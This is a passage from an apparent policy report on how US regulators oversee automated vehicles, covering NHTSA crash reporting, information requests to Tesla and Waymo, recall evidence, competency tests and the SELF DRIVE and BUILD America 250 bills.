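NHTSA does require crash reports. Under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The agency amended the order in 2025 and eased some of the requirements, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The current thresholds are:

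| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to the hospital | Report | Report |
| An airbag deploys | Report | Report |
| The crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being hit | Report | Report |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Report | No report |
| Only property damage, of $1,000 or more | Report | No report |
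| Only property damage, of less than $1,000 | No report | No report |

The $1,000 figure comes from ASA, a trade association for repair shops. Companies have five days to report the more serious crashes and can include those with only property damage in a monthly report. In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve collecting these reports for another three years.

The agency also checks whether companies report on time. In 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Late reports matter more for automated cars than for human drivers because every car running the same software can make the same mistake in the meantime.

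Even prompt reports omit mileage, which is why the IIHS team could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They also omit violations without a crash, such as driving past a school bus's stop arm, so an unknown unsafe scenario could occur hundreds of times before it produced a report.

### Information requests

NHTSA can fill some of these gaps because federal law lets it demand information for an investigation without waiting for a crash. In December 2025, it asked Tesla about cars that may have broken traffic law with Full Self-Driving engaged, including how well the system responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

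A letter of May 8, 2025, shows how much the agency can ask for before a service opens. Tesla had announced that it would start a robotaxi service in Austin that June, using a system based on Full Self-Driving. NHTSA was already investigating crashes in which Full Self-Driving was in use in poor visibility, and it sent Tesla nine groups of questions as part of that investigation (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025)). They included:

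| Subject | What NHTSA asked Tesla |
|---|---|
| Operating limits | What limits apply to weather, time of day, place and speed? Which of them does the car monitor, and which do staff monitor? What does the car do when it reaches one? |
| Competence | How well must the car drive before it can operate with supervision, and without it? Which skills fall short? |
| Interventions | How often do people in the car or at a remote site intervene, and how does Tesla count this? |
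| Readiness | Does Tesla use a safety case? Who decides that the system is safe enough, by name and role? |
| Testing | How does Tesla use simulation, test tracks, public roads and data from customers' cars? How does it find skills that have gotten worse? |
| Human benchmark | If Tesla compares the system with human drivers, where do the data come from? |
| Traffic law | How will Tesla check that cars obey the law, including in construction zones and around first responders? |
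| Visibility | How will the cars stay safe in glare, fog, dust, rain or snow? Does the answer change if the condition appears during a ride? |

The last question is useful because developers could easily test whether a robotaxi service refuses to start a ride in fog but overlook what a car does when it drives into a fog bank. The car has to respond, and stopping in a traffic lane may be dangerous too.

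NHTSA asked Tesla about simulation in only one part of one question. It asked how Tesla used simulation, but not which scenarios the simulator contained or how closely its results matched the road. Tesla could have answered fully by describing millions of simulated miles without telling the agency whether any of them included a fog bank. The agency did not ask about training data, either here or in its later letter to Waymo about school buses. However, it did ask about skills that have gotten worse, and a candid answer from Tesla could reveal the seesaw problem.

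Tesla had six weeks to reply, until June 19. NHTSA could use the answers to decide whether to investigate further, but Tesla didn't need the agency's approval to start the service. The penalty for refusing to answer is up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would cost at most about $10 million a year, which is little threat to a company of Tesla's size. The agency can also go to court to compel an answer.

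The public often sees NHTSA's questions but not the companies' answers, because companies can ask the agency to keep business information confidential. After the Austin service opened, NHTSA sent Tesla further questions on July 1. Tesla answered them in meetings and requested confidential treatment, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Outside researchers therefore can't check how well Tesla accounted for its tests.

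### Evidence that a recall worked

After an ordinary recall, owners take their cars to a dealer, and the manufacturer tells NHTSA how many it has repaired. That figure is useful when the repair is a new part that is certain to work, but much less useful for a robotaxi, because a company can update every car within days without fixing the behavior. Waymo had installed its school bus fix on every affected car well before most of the incidents that led NHTSA to open its recall query.

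The number of failures per encounter, before and after the fix, would be better evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally passes 1 in 200 of them, or 10 a week. To show with 95% confidence that a fix has reduced the rate to less than 1 in 2,000, the company would need about 6,000 encounters without a violation, which would take three weeks of school.

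The count of school bus encounters has to include buses that the cars failed to recognize. If a company searches its logs only for objects that its software labeled as school buses, it will leave out the worst failures and the fix will look better than it is. Footage from the buses' own cameras would provide an independent check. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in its first school bus investigation, so it can ask for this kind of evidence, but it has no standard rule requiring a company to supply it before a recall counts as finished.

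### The plan for behavioral competencies

In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, announced a plan to regulate driving behavior directly. The agency will first ask the public and the industry to help identify "behavioral competencies", the driving skills an automated car should have, along with tests to measure them. Officials hope to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison said in a Bloomberg interview, republished by Claims Journal, that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

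American law pushes NHTSA toward tests of this kind. Federal standards must be "stated in objective terms", and courts enforce this strictly. In 1972, a federal appeals court sent back an airbag standard partly because NHTSA had described the test dummy too loosely for different laboratories to get the same results. Manufacturers also have to certify their own cars, which they can do only if they know what the test is. The EU lets an authority choose a scenario the manufacturer hasn't seen, which would be hard to fit into this system.

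NHTSA could still make the tests less predictable. It could specify ranges instead of single values, such as any approach speed up to 45 mph and any light from noon to dusk, and pick the combination when it tests a car. A manufacturer would then have to train for the whole range. But this adds variety only within the situations on the list. If the list has a school bus stopped on a straight road, varying the speed and light will not recreate what happened in Atlanta, where a school bus blocked the driveway a Waymo car was leaving.

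A safety case lets the regulator ask about situations that nobody has listed, because the manufacturer has to claim that the car is acceptably safe throughout its operational design domain. A reviewer can ask how the company searched for new kinds of bus stop, how often its cars still meet one, and what the company will do when that happens. The answers may be poor, and the company may not know about the dangerous kind either. With a fixed list, though, a manufacturer that passes has no reason to answer such questions, and NHTSA learns about an unlisted situation as a possible defect after cars have failed in it.

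It is also hard for a manufacturer to be certain of a test result when its software performs differently from run to run. The small lidar-guided car that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested passed the same course in only half of its runs. Suppose a competency test requires a car to pass ten runs out of ten. A car that fails 5% of its runs would still pass the test 60% of the time, while a car that fails 1% of its runs would be rejected about one time in ten. More runs would distinguish the two cars more reliably, but neither manufacturer could be certain of the result beforehand.

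The tests still have value despite these objections. A manufacturer shouldn't be able to sell a car that fails a stationary school bus test, but no federal standard currently prevents this. The tests would work best as a minimum requirement alongside a safety case.

### Interference with first responders

In July 2026, without waiting for the new requirements, NHTSA told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances. It said that an automated vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Morrison pointed out that emergency crews don't bring extra people to move stranded cars, and planned to meet developers about the problem.

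The agency did not include a test with its demand, so a company can't tell exactly what would satisfy it. Congress may supply a standard. Representative Kevin Mullin of California has introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which supporters say would set nationwide rules for keeping automated cars out of emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)).

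A useful test would need more than one car. On a closed track, a single robotaxi might pull aside correctly for a fire truck and get quick help from a remote assistant if it hesitated. During the San Francisco blackout, remote assistants received so many requests from cars at once that they fell behind. Regulators would have to test the remote assistance center under that kind of load, as well as the car.

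### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) on February 5, 2026. It would require manufacturers to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one. NHTSA would have to turn this requirement into a federal safety standard by September 30, 2027.

In the safety case, the manufacturer would describe the system's hardware and software, its operational design domain and the methods used to find hazards. It would also analyze the car's safety performance and state the criteria for judging it acceptable. These items could reveal a good deal about coverage. For example, a hazard analysis that omitted a child stepping out from behind a school bus would be a clear warning. But the list of required contents doesn't include simulation or training data, so a manufacturer could describe both as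 briefly as it liked unless NHTSA's later rules required more.

The manufacturer would also have to explain how the system meets a set of competencies. One is detecting and responding to objects and events "likely to be present" in the operational design domain, including emergency vehicles and school buses. Another applies the same limit to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. School buses clearly qualify, but a pedestrian thrown under the car by another driver probably doesn't. A company could reasonably treat the rarest situations as outside these competencies, leaving them covered only by the general requirement that the system pose no unreasonable risk.

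Sidley's analysis of the draft, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the bill would put terms that aren't objective, like "likely", "appropriately" and "sufficient", into a federal standard that must be objective. If NHTSA rejected a safety case because the car didn't respond "appropriately" to school buses, the manufacturer could argue that it had met the requirement as it understood it.

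The bill would require a safety case for each "version" of a system but doesn't define the word, so it is unclear which software updates would need a new one. If every release counts, a company that updates its cars weekly would need about 50 safety cases a year, although each would mostly repeat the last. If only a major redesign counts, Waymo's August 2025 update, which led its cars to pass school buses, might not have required a new safety case.

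### Who would see the safety case?

A manufacturer would have to give its safety case to NHTSA only if the agency asked for it, and wouldn't need approval before selling the car. At a House hearing on the draft in January 2026, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the requirements "problematic" because companies wouldn't have to submit safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. The bill Latta introduced the following month kept this arrangement.

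The industry mostly responded by calling for national rules. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, told the hearing that automated cars will reduce crashes and that national standards are the best way to support their "safe and immediate deployment". Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, urged Congress to adopt a comprehensive federal framework in Senate testimony the next month (Farrah (2026), in *Hit the Road, Mac*).

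Brooks's argument still applies even though national rules would spare companies from meeting different requirements in each state. A company that already has a safety case could send it to NHTSA at almost no cost. If the agency has to ask, it will probably do so mainly after a crash or a complaint, which is how it already works. Routine submission would let NHTSA compare companies' lists of scenarios and notice when one omits something the others include.

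The bill would also stop states from prohibiting the sale of an automated vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, and from requiring their own reports of crashes that the federal rules covered. Sidley notes that states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating license. It is uncertain how much of California's permit system would survive. If a court struck down California's requirement for a safety case before testing, the state would lose that advance review, and the bill would only let NHTSA request the safety case.

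### Crash data under the bill

For automated driving systems, the bill would replace the Standing General Order with a national crash database. Manufacturers would also report every quarter how many miles their systems had driven, which would make it possible to calculate rough crash rates for Tesla and Zoox. The rates would be rough because the bill would require only total mileage, without a breakdown by city or type of road, and estimates of human crash rates around San Francisco differed by a factor of five depending on the area and method. The mileage requirement would end five years after NHTSA issued the rule.

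In other ways, the database would contain less than NHTSA collects now. It would leave out crashes with only property damage unless a vehicle needed towing. Companies would have at least 30 days after a crash to report it, instead of five days after learning of it. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts asked for more data on unexpected stops and how they affect first responders, but the bill doesn't require any.

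### Where the bills stand

In February 2026, a House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell of Michigan, who had written the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill, though she expected the parties to agree eventually. According to Smart Cities Dive, opponents were concerned about the limits on state powers and the weak reporting requirements.

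Supporters then hoped to attach the bill to a larger transportation package. The committee responsible for car safety passed the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389) as part of that package, but without any major provisions on automated driving. Provisions on automated trucks got further when the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) on May 22. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe that act in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, but despite the title, only the committee had passed it.

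The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for automated trucks and buses. A manufacturer would need a safety case showing that its vehicle is at least as safe as one driven by a human. A new fleet wouldn't have driven enough miles to show this for deaths, so its safety case would depend heavily on simulation and on estimates from less serious crashes. The bill would also require a human operator on board automated vehicles that carry mainly children, such as school buses, or certain hazardous materials.

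As of early December 2026, none of these bills has become law. The full House has not voted on the BUILD America 250 Act and is unlikely to do so before the new Congress begins in January, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Existing transportation programs run only until December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*), but Congress can extend them again without adding anything about automated driving.

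Bills that haven't passed expire with the old Congress, so supporters will have to introduce them again. Rick Larsen, who is likely to lead the House transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD America 250 Act. The SELF DRIVE Act gave NHTSA almost 20 months from its introduction to write the safety case standard. If a new version were introduced in February 2027 with the same interval, the standard would be due in the fall of 2028, a few months before officials' own deadline for the behavioral competencies.
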